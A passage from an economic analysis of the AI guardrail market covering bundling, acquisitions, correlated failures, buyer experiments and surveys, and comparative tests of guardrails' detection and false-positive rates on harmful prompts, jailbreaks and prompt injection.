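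### Bundling as a barrier to newcomers

A bundle can also keep specialists from starting up. Nalebuff (2004) argued in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* that a company with market power in two products can defend both by selling them together, without having to set a low price for either.

Suppose 1,000 companies would each pay between nothing and $100,000 a year for a guardrail, with every amount equally likely. The same holds for an agent monitor, and what a company would pay for one is unrelated to what it would pay for the other. A vendor that sells the two separately does best by charging $50,000 for each. If the vendor kept its price the same, a newcomer with an equally good guardrail could charge slightly less, win all 500 guardrail customers and take in nearly $25 million a year.

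If the vendor sells only the pair, its best price is about $82,000. The newcomer then appeals only to companies that want a guardrail but care little about the monitor. Even if the vendor again keeps its price unchanged, the newcomer's best price is about $30,000, which brings in about $11 million from about 360 companies. If a guardrail costs $15 million to build and run, the newcomer enters when the products are sold separately but not when they are sold only as a pair.

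Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*, similarly concluded that large bundles of digital goods can discourage newcomers, even those with better products or lower costs. A vendor with a large bundle can also enter a new market by adding one product and take most of the sales from the company already there. Single-product companies may then have less reason to innovate, though bundlers may have more.

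### What bundling does for coverage

The case for bundling is that it reaches buyers who would otherwise go without. Bakos and Brynjolfsson's *Bundling Information Goods* considers products that cost almost nothing to copy. Suppose companies value a security tool at anything from zero to $10,000, all amounts equally likely. A seller with no competition charges $5,000, and half the companies go without, although supplying them would cost almost nothing. If the seller instead offers many unrelated tools for one price, a company that cares little about one tool usually cares a lot about another. Most companies therefore value the bundle at close to $5,000 per tool, and the seller can price it just below that and sell to nearly everyone.

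Coverage rises from half to almost all, but customers gain little financially because the seller captures nearly all of the value. This result depends on customers' tastes for the different tools being unrelated. That may not be true of security products, since a company that sees no need for a guardrail may not see the need for a monitor either. Bakos and Brynjolfsson found that a seller facing groups with systematically different tastes does better by offering each group its own bundle. Selling products together can also reduce suppliers' production and contracting costs, and a built-in tool saves the customer the $10,000 of integration work in the purchase above.

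A weaker free tool can still raise average protection if it reaches enough organisations that would otherwise have had none. Suppose every organisation moves to the free guardrail that stops 60% of losses. If a share s of them would otherwise have had the 80% tool and the rest would have had nothing, average protection without the bundle would have been 80% × s, so the move lowers the average only if s is above 75%. If the organisations differ in size, s should be measured as a share of total expected losses. If the free tool stops only 20% of losses, the threshold drops to 25%.

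In the IANS survey, only 15% of organisations filtered their models' outputs, far below 75%, so a decent free guardrail would raise average protection today. But the relevant figure is the share that would have bought a specialist's tool over the following years if no free one had been available. That share could be much higher than 15%, especially if regulators or insurers began to ask for guardrails.

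Bundling might even raise the quality of the tools themselves. Dana and Spier (2015), in *Do Tying, Bundling, and Other Purchase Restraints Increase Product Quality?*, take the example of printers and ink. People buy a printer rarely, so its maker has little to lose by making it badly. If customers also have to buy the maker's ink at a marked-up price, a disappointed customer can punish the maker by printing less. The maker keeps quality high if

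m × [1/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δπ)] ≥ c

where m is the profit on ink each year, c is the amount the maker saves by building a bad printer, δ is the value today of a dollar next year, and π is the chance that a bad printer gives no sign of being bad in a given year. If δ is 0.9, c is 50, and a bad printer has an even chance of giving itself away each year, a yearly profit of about 6 is enough. If the chance is only 1%, the maker needs about 61. If bad printers never give themselves away, the bracket is zero and no profit is large enough.

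Platform vendors have large profits at stake, which gives them a reason to maintain quality. Dana and Spier (2018), in *Bundling and quality assurance*, add that customers who buy two products from one company are better informed and can punish it more severely for poor quality. But reputation still has limits, because customers rarely notice missed attacks and find it hard to leave a cloud provider.

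### When the platform buys the specialist

A platform vendor that wants a better guardrail can buy the company that makes one. Whether this improves or worsens protection depends partly on how founders respond to the prospect of selling their company.

Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, argued that a newcomer may enter a market just to make the established company buy it out. He gave a numerical example in a textbook chapter, *Entry* (2003). The newcomer would have to spend 300 on capacity but would earn only 299 by competing, so it would normally stay out. But competition also hurts the established company. Not counting what they already spent on capacity, the two firms would earn 598 in total if they competed, while a single owner of both would earn 1,424. A merger is therefore worth 826. If they split that equally, the newcomer sells for 299 + 413 = 712 and makes a profit of 412,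 instead of losing 1 by competing.

Customers benefit in the example because the merged firm has more capacity and charges 55 instead of 60. Rasmusen also noted that the effect weakens when many newcomers are waiting to enter, since buying one of them doesn't end the competition. The market for AI safety tools fits that description fairly well, so acquirers probably pay more for technology and staff than for an end to competition.

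The evidence from software is mixed. Eisfeld (2025), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, used product data to estimate a model of start-ups' decisions to enter business software markets. In simulations, a ban on all acquisitions of start-ups reduced entry by about 16% in the average market, which supports Rasmusen. Blocking only the expensive deals made by established companies slightly raised entry. No regulator has tried either policy. Rajagopalan, Yue and Wu, who studied more than 279,000 app developers in Apple's App Store, argue that the advantages an acquirer gains from a deal can discourage others from entering.

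The acquirer may also shelve what it buys. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years, before and after changes of ownership. When the acquirer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way, the acquired project was 23.4% less likely to continue than one bought by a company without such an overlap. The difference was concentrated among acquirers that faced few competitors or had a patent with years left to run.

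Innocent explanations did not fit well. The pattern also held for companies with a single drug, so it did not arise only because acquirers kept the best of several projects. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the acquirer, which suggests that most acquirers were not buying companies for their scientists. Acquisitions of overlapping projects also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the US competition authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions. They call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, because the chance of selling to a rival may also encourage people to start drug projects.

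By this theory, a platform vendor with no guardrail of its own has no reason to shelve one it buys. The motive is also weaker for a vendor whose own guardrail is free, because it has no separate guardrail profits to protect. A likelier harm in software, which falls between the two theories, is that the acquirer keeps the product but offers it only to its own customers, so companies on other clouds lose it.

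### One tool, one failure

An average detection rate does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose any guardrail has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious hole, and 100 organisations need a guardrail. On average, five of them will have a faulty one each year, whether they all use the same product or are split equally among ten. With ten products that fail independently, there is a 40% chance each year that at least one fails, usually leaving ten organisations open to attack. With one product, there is a 5% chance each year that all 100 are open to attack at once.

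The single large failure is worse if the organisations depend on one another, as hospitals in the same region do, or if they all need help from the same few specialists. A popular product also attracts more effort from attackers. If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $1,000 per victim, it loses money against a product with ten users and makes money against one with 100. But a large vendor can spend more on looking for weaknesses, and one fix protects every customer. Ten products spread the risk only if they fail for different reasons. If their makers rely on the same AI model or the same collection of test attacks, the products may miss the same attacks.

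The same question arises inside a single company, where the buyer in the purchase example could keep the free guardrail and run the specialist's alongside it. If the two tools miss attacks independently, 40% × 20% = 8% of the losses get through, and the specialist's product saves an extra $64,000. If the specialist's product catches everything the free one catches and more, it saves an extra $40,000. The buyer can't determine which is true from detection rates alone, and would have to deal with false alarms from both tools.

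### Facts that would decide between the accounts

The theories make different predictions about things that researchers can observe.

| What to look at | If bundling lowers protection | If bundling raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled and specialist tools in tests on new attacks | A wide gap that lasts | A small or shrinking gap |
| What users of the bundled tool had before | Mostly a specialist's tool | Mostly nothing |
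| Specialists after a platform starts to bundle | Less research, few new companies | Continued research, new companies |
| A specialist's product after its sale | Updates stop, or only the acquirer's customers can get it | Updates continue and reach more users |
| Failures across many organisations | Many fail at once | Failures are rare and quickly fixed |

No single row is enough. Specialists lose sales when a platform shuts them out, but also when the platform's own tool becomes good enough that paying more makes no sense. Sales figures therefore need to be compared with test results from the same years, which is one reason to study Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Large companies' acquisitions of AI guardrail makers are too recent to show whether the products will keep improving. Tests also cannot measure products that nobody built, so it is worth tracking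 from the beginning how many new specialists enter the market after a platform starts bundling.

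## How buyers choose: experiments, interviews and surveys

The models of hidden quality and bundling make assumptions about how buyers behave when they cannot tell good tools from bad ones. Researchers have checked these assumptions with experiments, interviews and surveys. The experiments record real choices, but by members of the public rather than professional security buyers. The interviews and surveys do reach these professionals, but mostly record their opinions.

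### Choosing among AI systems that look alike

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market for AI systems and paid 330 people to use it. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision alone or hand it to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins and a wrong one earned nothing.

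Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. After every decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct, and ten new systems replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's score on an accuracy test, which Erlei and colleagues call partial disclosure. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a guardrail can do well on a published test and badly on attacks the test leaves out. Only a low score was therefore conclusive. Under full disclosure, one last group, which faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one.

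The chance of a correct answer follows from these figures.

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking a system at random | Picking a system with a high score | Answering alone (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 55% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 55% |

A person of average skill does best to use AI when three systems are bad, with or without the scores, and to avoid it when nine are bad, unless full disclosure identifies the good one. The scores should change the decision only when six are bad. A random pick then earns 13.5 coins on average, 3 fewer than answering alone, while a pick among the high scorers earns 19.5, 3 more than answering alone.

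People who saw only names handed over fewer decisions when more systems were bad, but they cut back much too little. Across this group and those who saw scores, participants handed over 60% of decisions when three of the ten systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Erlei and colleagues also asked participants how many of the ten systems were bad. They guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses hardly improved over the experiment.

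The scores changed which systems people picked, but did not change how often people used AI in any of the three pools. Participants who saw scores earned 36.4 more coins per ten-decision task when three systems were bad and 23.8 more when six were, or about 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers out of ten. When nine were bad, the gain was 8 coins, too small to tell apart from chance. Scores could not help much there because three of the four high scorers were bad.

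The group with full disclosure earned 91.4 more coins per task than people who saw only names. But this group handed over only 57.7% of its decisions, although its members could always identify a system that was right nine times in ten. This cost them about 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected to earn. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment was not designed to separate them.

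If companies behaved the same way, publishing the detection rates of guardrails would move buyers from weak products to better ones but would lead few companies without a guardrail to buy one. Average protection could rise a good deal among existing customers while the share of companies with a guardrail stayed the same.

The experiment cannot show whether bad products drive out good ones. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so good sellers could not leave the market as they do in Akerlof's model. The participants were lay people recruited online, and they received accurate scores for free.

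Participants in the experiment got far better feedback than a guardrail's owner does. They were told immediately, 30 times, whether they had chosen well, and still learned little about the market. Companies that rarely hear about missed attacks would presumably learn less. But a company keeps the same guardrail for years, so it can get to know one product, which participants couldn't do because the pool they chose from kept changing.

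### Explanations and answers

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested how people use an algorithm's advice when they never learn the right answer. In each of 16 rounds, the 1,263 participants estimated how many dots were in an image (between 942 and 3,084), with a minute for each guess. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up the result. It always guessed too low because the areas were always near the edges, where there were fewer dots.

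Participants who received no further help could not judge how good the algorithm was, and Biermann and colleagues concluded that algorithmic advice has traits of a credence good. Participants who received an explanation of how the algorithm worked, including a picture of the areas it sampled, relied on it less, but their estimates did not improve. Those who learned the true number after each round also relied on it less, and their estimates did improve. Participants who received both the explanation and the true numbers did no better than those who received neither.

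The revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), drops the credence good from its title and gives the idea little weight because the result depends heavily on the task. It also points out that learning the true number of dots may have helped for a reason unrelated to judging the algorithm, since someone who knows that the last image had 2,000 has a good starting point for the next one. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that feedback teaches people to judge advice than it first appears.

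The finding about explanations matters more for AI safety tools, since vendors usually provide explanations. A buyer who reads that a guardrail compares messages with known attacks may rightly suspect that it misses new ones, but still doesn't know how many it misses or whether a rival's guardrail misses fewer. In the dot experiment, people who understood the flaw had no better alternative to the algorithm. Its estimates, though always too low, were on average closer to the truth than unaided guesses in most rounds.

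### What professional buyers say

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) is the most detailed account of how companies choose security products. Joseph Hubback, a consultant, interviewed more than 100 people for it, about half of them CISOs and the rest vendors, regulators, company chairs and testing organisations. Ninety percent said security technology was less effective than it needed to be and that this helped attackers succeed.

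Garrison Technology, a security vendor that also supplies highly secure government environments, paid for Hubback's time and stands to gain if buyers start to demand deeper testing. Hubback kept editorial control. Hubback chose the interviewees for their expertise, so the 90% figure applies to this group and not to buyers in general. Hubback first asked open questions and then suggested an economic cause, that sellers know more than buyers. Everyone who saw a problem agreed, but this is weaker evidence than if they had proposed the explanation themselves.

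The headline figure also changed as people repeated it. *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* (Shread, 2022) reported from a conference panel led by Hubback that about 90% of buyers were not getting the effectiveness vendors claimed, but only about half of the people interviewed were CISOs. A former JP Morgan Chase managing director on the panel rejected the word "lemons", arguing that vendors do not set out to make bad products. Marketing departments make dramatic claims, and companies' computer systems are so complex that hardly any single tool could live up to those claims.

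The interviewees' descriptions of how they buy are more useful than the 90% figure. When Hubback asked how they judged whether a product worked, almost all needed a couple of minutes to think, and none mentioned a common definition. More than half of the CISOs mentioned peers' opinions without prompting. About 35% mentioned certificates or standards, and around 20% mentioned penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. Many said they stuck with well-known brands, however well the products performed.

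Vendors respond to buyers like these with advertising. Debate Security cites an analysis of six large security companies that together spent 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing, compared with 17% at Microsoft. One would expect this spending if buyers cannot see quality, though a crowded market might produce it even with well-informed buyers.

Three surveys asked larger groups about similar doubts. The research firm Ponemon Institute surveyed 577 IT and security staff in the United States for *The Cybersecurity Illusion* (2019). Valimail, which sells email security, surveyed 296 security professionals in the same year, and Help Net Security summarised the results in *CISOs are skeptical about claims made by cybersecurity vendors*. The security company Sophos hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 5,000 IT and security decision-makers in 17 countries for *The Cybersecurity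 Trust Reality in 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Sponsor's business | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, 577 people | AttackIQ sells simulated attacks for testing defences | Their security leaders are "not certain if the technologies deployed are working as promised" | 53% |
| Ponemon Institute, 577 people | AttackIQ, as above | They have seen a product report that it blocked an attack when it had not | 63% |
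| Valimail, in Help Net Security, 296 people | Email security | Products deliver value "sometimes", but proving it is difficult or impossible | 42% |
| Valimail, in Help Net Security, 296 people | Email security | Most or all vendors rely on unclear, opaque and ambiguous data | 53% |
| Sophos, 5,000 people | A broad range of security products | Judging the trustworthiness of new vendors is challenging | 79% |
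| Sophos, 5,000 people | As above | Judging the trustworthiness of existing vendors is challenging | 62% |

All three sponsors have something to gain from these doubts. AttackIQ sells a way to check products, and Sophos ends its report by inviting readers to its own Trust Center, a website with security information about the company. Because the sponsors share this interest, the agreement among their surveys is weaker evidence than agreement among independent surveys would be.

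The first figure in the table mostly measures what staff thought of their bosses' knowledge. Ponemon Institute presents it as 53% of IT experts admitting that they don't know how well their tools work, but the statement was about the respondents' security leaders, and only 17% of the respondents were themselves heads of IT or security. Larry Ponemon told Axios, in *Users in dark about security products' effectiveness*, that the truth was probably worse, because people tend to overstate their confidence. But only 3.6% of the people the institute approached ended up in the sample, so the figure could also be too high if people with doubts about their tools were keener to answer.

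The finding that 63% had seen a product falsely report a block is better evidence, because it concerns an event rather than an impression. It shows that a tool's own reports can mislead, but it is little guide to how often they do. The companies surveyed used 47 security products on average. If each product had only a 2% chance of ever being caught making a false report, about 61% of companies would have caught at least one.

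Doubt also varied by type of product. Among Ponemon's respondents, 62% were confident that their organisation could judge the effectiveness of tools that stop sensitive data leaving the company. The figure was 40% for endpoint security, which protects laptops and servers, and 19% for decoy systems that lure attackers. A company can check a data-loss tool by trying to send out a marked file, which may explain why confidence was highest for these tools. Staging a realistic attack on a laptop takes much more work.

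A more recent survey found far more confidence. According to CIO Influence, Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing, surveyed 750 security leaders and practitioners in the United States and Europe for a 2026 report. Of the CISOs, 97% were confident that their endpoint protection would detect an attacker, but only 12% reported testing it in the previous three months. Besides using a different sample, Horizon3.ai asked whether people believed the tool worked, while Ponemon asked whether they could find out how well it worked. A CISO can be sure of a product without being able to check it. The 12% figure would also leave out most companies that test once a year.

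Sophos asked people who found vendors hard to judge why they found it hard. The most common answer, at 47%, was that vendors' information was not factual or detailed enough, and 43% said their own organisation lacked the skills or knowledge. Clearer product documentation would help the first group more than the second.

Sophos also asked what most influences trust in a vendor. Evidence of good security practice, such as certificates, outside assessments and rewards for reporting flaws, came top. Performance in independent tests came seventh of 13 for both senior leaders and IT staff, behind analysts' reports and expert commentary in the press. The categories overlap, since the first includes outside assessments, but the ranking suggests that many buyers would not put a published detection rate first even if they had one. Trust also covers more than detection, so a company may trust a vendor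 to handle an incident openly without knowing how many attacks its product misses.

The experience of peers came 12th for leaders and 11th for IT staff, yet more than half of the CISOs in Debate Security's interviews brought up peers on their own. People may name certificates when surveyed about trust but call a colleague when they buy. The CISOs Hubback interviewed, many of them at very large companies, may also have better-informed colleagues to call.

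### Buyers who test

Some buyers test thoroughly. Debate Security describes secure government organisations that inspect a product's design in depth, test it and examine how the vendor works. Most private companies compare documents, with an occasional penetration test. Exceptions include a telecoms company that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on each detailed set of product tests in its own laboratories. The CISO of an aerospace and defence company said that its laboratory often finds vendor claims it can't substantiate, especially for new kinds of product.

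One chief technology officer estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% investigate to some extent, and 1% test it fully. Hubback shared these figures with some other interviewees, who broadly agreed. The figures are still educated guesses, since nobody has measured the actual shares.

In interviews for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018), 12 of 13 security staff described some way to evaluate detection tools. They looked at accuracy and the burden on security staff and users, and some tried a tool out before deploying it widely. Such a trial shows false alarms and slow computers, but it doesn't show missed attacks unless the team stages attacks.

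Buyers outside security seem to consider protection even later. In *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities buy educational technology, nine interviewees stressed features and reliability and nine stressed budget, while security usually came up later in the process. These interviews may be a better guide to how a team adding a chatbot to a website chooses protection than interviews with the CISOs of global banks.

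Not testing can be a sensible decision. The company from the bundling example expects to lose $200,000 a year to attacks without protection, has a free guardrail, and could switch to a specialist's for $35,000. If the specialist's guardrail is equally likely to stop 20 percentage points more of the losses or 20 points less, the company keeps the free one unless it runs a test. A perfect test has an even chance of showing that the specialist's is better, in which case switching would save $40,000 for $35,000, so the test is worth only $2,500 a year. For a company that expects to lose $20 million, at the same prices, the test is worth nearly $2 million. Only the second company could justify a laboratory that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

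The few who test could still guide everyone else, since CISOs ask one another for advice. If the 80/19/1 estimate is right and a CISO asks five peers at random, there is a 5% chance that at least one has tested the product fully and a 67% chance that at least one has looked into it at least partly. The chances are probably higher for a bank, whose CISO asks other banks, and lower for a small retailer. A peer's advice may also not apply to the buyer's own company. Grace Cassy, another member of the 2022 panel and co-founder of a programme for security start-ups, warned that a product that works in one environment may not work in another.

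There is little evidence that testing leads to better purchases. Debate Security describes how much effort expert buyers put in, but does not compare the products they chose with the ones they rejected.

### Doubts about quality and actual purchases

There is less research on how companies choose AI safety tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, while 37% had processes for evaluating AI security. Such a process could be anything from a questionnaire to a full test. Together with the low rate of adversarial testing in the IANS survey, this suggests that most buyers of guardrails have no measurements of their own. These findings don't show which guardrails they buy, or whether having measurements would change their choices.

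None of the surveys above compared what people said about judging quality with what they then bought. Debate Security's interviews suggest, however, that many buyers are not looking for quality. The chief technology officer who gave the 80/19/1 estimate said that the 80% were just trying to meet a compliance objective. A banking CISO told Hubback that regulators are satisfied if a company buys the industry's standard products. Company leaders usually invest enough to keep up with their peers, assuming that products differ little, and many take a closer interest only after a serious attack. Such buyers may be ignorant of quality mainly because they have little reason to learn about it.

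In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who received accurate scores for free used them immediately, but they also earned coins for every correct answer. If an auditor accepts any guardrail, a manager who needs one for the audit will pass with a 60% detection rate as well as with a 90% one. Published scores may therefore have little effect on what such managers choose.

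## What tests of AI guardrails show about differences in quality

Buyers can consult published tests of guardrails, and those run by researchers who sell no guardrail show large differences in quality. On one set of harmful requests, the best tool missed 5% and the worst missed 82%. But most tests of the big cloud companies' guardrails come from rivals and consultancies, and the results differ so widely that a buyer could find support for almost any choice.

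### Tests by researchers who sell no guardrail

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found 13 guardrails, four open-source and nine closed. They tested all four open-source tools. They asked the makers of the closed products for access but could test only three, because the other owners did not take part. Some vendors published so little that Palit and Woods had to rely on press releases to learn what the products did.

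Grossman's apple box example suggests that buyers should think worse of the six missing products. That may be unfair, since a company can ignore a request from two academics for reasons unrelated to quality. Buyers still have no neutral score for two-thirds of the closed products.

The seven tools performed very differently on 500 prompts, 379 of which were attacks. Lakera Guard, from a specialist vendor, caught 50% of the attacks and flagged 5.7% of the harmless prompts. The open-source Rebuff caught 84% of the attacks but flagged 68% of the harmless prompts and took 29 seconds per message. Palit and Woods wrote some of the attacks themselves and generated others with existing tools, and they were unsure how closely these resembled real attacks.

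A later, larger neutral comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Some of the systems are dedicated guardrails, and others are general-purpose models that the researchers asked to classify each message. In one part of the test, the researchers ran 24 systems on 1,100 clearly harmful requests and 300 clearly harmless ones.

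| System | Maker and form | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba, downloadable guardrail | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, downloadable general-purpose model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM, downloadable guardrail | 93.1% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera, online service | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI, free online service | 74.1% | 2.3% |
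| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, downloadable guardrail | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Azure text analysis | Microsoft, online service | 52.9% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google, downloadable guardrail | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The Azure figure comes from a single run and the others from five. Llama Guard 4 let through almost six times as many harmful requests as Qwen3Guard, and a company can download either. The choice matters much less among the best systems, because eight of the 24 caught between 92.4% and 94.9% of harmful requests.

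The test is less informative about false alarms. It included only 300 harmless requests, so a measured rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

The ranking changed on jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to break its safety rules. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. On prompt injection, PIGuard, a downloadable detector, caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. But PIGuard flagged 58.5% of the harmless requests in the jailbreak test. A buyer therefore needs to know which test a score comes from.

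Results for downloadable guardrails are fairly consistent across tests. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four of them on the same items. WildGuard missed 10.9% of the harmful content, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, WildGuard also did well, Llama Guard 4 missed about 30%, and a smaller ShieldGemma came last. False-positive rates were less consistent. WildGuard flagged 13.1% of harmless items in one test and 0.3% in the other, which left out borderline cases.

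The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built another neutral test, GuardBench, from 40 datasets in five languages. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best of them scored 86%, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored 76% to 82%. IBM had a reason to publicise this result, but it did not design the test, and Granite Guardian's third place in the table above supports the result.

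### Tests by consultancies and a competitor

The consultancy Wavestone compared nine products, including the guardrails of AWS, Microsoft and Google, on their default settings. Its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* reports that these three did well on a public set of prompts, two-thirds of which were legitimate. In a further test with an automated attack tool, each blocked 95% to 97% of the attack prompts. Wavestone discloses no ties to the vendors, but it doesn't give the number of prompts.

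*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), written for ML6, a consultancy with offices in Belgium and the Netherlands, reports a very different result. ML6 ran about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful, through four products on default or near-default settings. AWS caught 32.7% of the harmful prompts, Microsoft 63.8%, Cisco 84.3% and Google 84.6%. Cisco ranked first overall because it flagged 8.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with Google's 15.5%. Sendín's biography mentions industry collaborations with Cisco. That connection does not invalidate the result, but someone without it needs to confirm Cisco's first place.

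Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* tested three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing protection. The team turned every filter to its strictest setting and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had all previously worked against a model.

| | Jailbreaks blocked on the way in | Harmless prompts blocked on the way in |
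|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platforms 2 and 3 were almost equally good at stopping attacks, but Platform 3 blocked about 20 times as many harmless prompts, mostly mathematics questions. A buyer who saw only detection rates would choose Platform 3, which blocked one in eight harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't name the platforms, so buyers can't act on it.

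### Vendors testing their rivals

Three guardrail vendors have published tests of their competitors, and each put its own product first.

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) was written by employees of Beijing Caizhi Tech, which makes DKnownAI Guard. They drew 1,018 prompts from eight public collections of attacks and relabelled each by hand, judging 852 harmful and 166 harmless. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of the harmful prompts, ten more prompts than Lakera Guard. It correctly let through 150 of the harmless ones, one more than AWS. A few labelling decisions by the vendor's own staff could account for margins this small.

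NeuralTrust tested its jailbreak detector in July 2026 on 21,600 prompts in nine languages, half of them attacks. The detector caught 92.0%, compared with 74.1% for AWS and 33.0% for Microsoft's Prompt Shields. NeuralTrust says it compared the products at matched false-positive rates, but its detector's rate was 2.3% and both rivals' rates rounded to zero. It acknowledges a "home-field advantage" because it built the test around its own categories of attack.

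GuardionAI publishes the *Prompt Security Leaderboard*, where its ModernGuard has a detection rate of 84.6% and a false-positive rate of 16.3%. Every other scored product caught less than a third of the attacks. The leaderboard lists Lakera Guard and three downloadable tools below these products, without scores.

The table gives the scores of the same three cloud products in the five tests that name them. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

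| Test | Does the tester sell a guardrail? | Winner | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Security Leaderboard* | Yes | GuardionAI | 5.7%, 0.3% | 27.9%, 2.4% | 10.7%, 4.7% |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreaks | Yes | NeuralTrust | 74.1%, 0.0% | 33.0%, 0.0% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | DKnownAI | 87.2%, 10.2% | 83.9%, 14.5% | Not tested |
| Sendín | No, but has worked with Cisco | Cisco | 32.7%, 6.9% | 63.8%, 10.9% | 84.6%, 15.5% |
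| Wavestone, attack tool | No | No clear winner | 95–97%, not given | 95–97%, not given | 95–97%, not given |

AWS's detection rate ranges from under 6% to at least 95% across the tests. In the four tests with exact figures for both AWS and Microsoft, AWS caught more than Microsoft in two and less in the other two. Buyers therefore can't get a consistent ranking by ignoring each vendor's own score and looking only at how it ranks the others, even though GuardionAI, for example, has no reason to favour Microsoft over AWS.

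If the products in each vendor's test had been equally good and the tests neutral, the chance of all three vendors winning their own tests would have been about 2% (1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4). All three could have won without cheating, because a company trains its guardrail on the attacks it considers important and then tends to build its test from the same attacks. A vendor that loses its own comparison also has little reason to publish it.

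A fourth vendor, Guardrails AI, runs an index of 24 systems, and Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own products lead most categories. When Wavestone tested Guardrails AI's software on default settings, the software marked every prompt as malicious.

### Settings and thresholds

Most guardrails give each message a score or confidence level, and the customer sets the threshold at which the guardrail blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a product's detection rate depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

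NeuralTrust's test of toxic messages shows how this can change a ranking. It used 10,753 toxic messages and 10,800 harmless ones. Like many tests, it ranked products by F1 score, which combines catches and errors in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Product and setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
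| NeuralTrust, threshold 0.95 | 9,527 | 1,226 | 162 | 0.932 |
| AWS, most sensitive setting | 9,473 | 1,280 | 5 or fewer | 0.937 |
| NeuralTrust, threshold 0.85 | 9,904 | 849 | 259 | 0.947 |

AWS wins if NeuralTrust's threshold is 0.95, and NeuralTrust wins if it is 0.85. NeuralTrust uses 0.85 for its headline figures.

The ranking also depends on the share of messages that are toxic. Half were toxic in this test, but suppose only 1,000 in 100,000 are toxic on a company's website. At 0.85, NeuralTrust's detector would catch 921 of them and raise about 2,400 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.43. AWS would catch 881 and raise at most about 50 false alarms, for an F1 of at least 0.91. A company that cares most about catching abuse might still prefer NeuralTrust, but it couldn't learn from the published F1 scores that this would mean wrongly blocking about 2,300 more messages.

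Settings can also change which of two rivals does better in a third-party test. With both on their most sensitive settings, AWS caught 88.1% of the toxic messages and Microsoft caught 84.0%. On its middle setting, AWS would have caught 67.6%, well below Microsoft. A test on default settings therefore partly measures how cautious each vendor was in choosing them, which still matters to customers who keep the defaults.

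Downloadable guardrails have the same problem. Qwen3Guard ranked first in the test by Waibl and colleagues because they counted messages it labelled "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted those messages as harmless, its detection rate would have fallen from 94.9% to 82.3% and its rank to seventeenth.

### What counts as an attack

Testers also disagree about what a guardrail should block. Waibl and colleagues count blocking a harmless request phrased like a jailbreak as a false positive, which is why Lakera Guard's false-positive rate was so high. A bank might want to block such requests, since few honest customers write that way, and would then consider many of these blocks correct.

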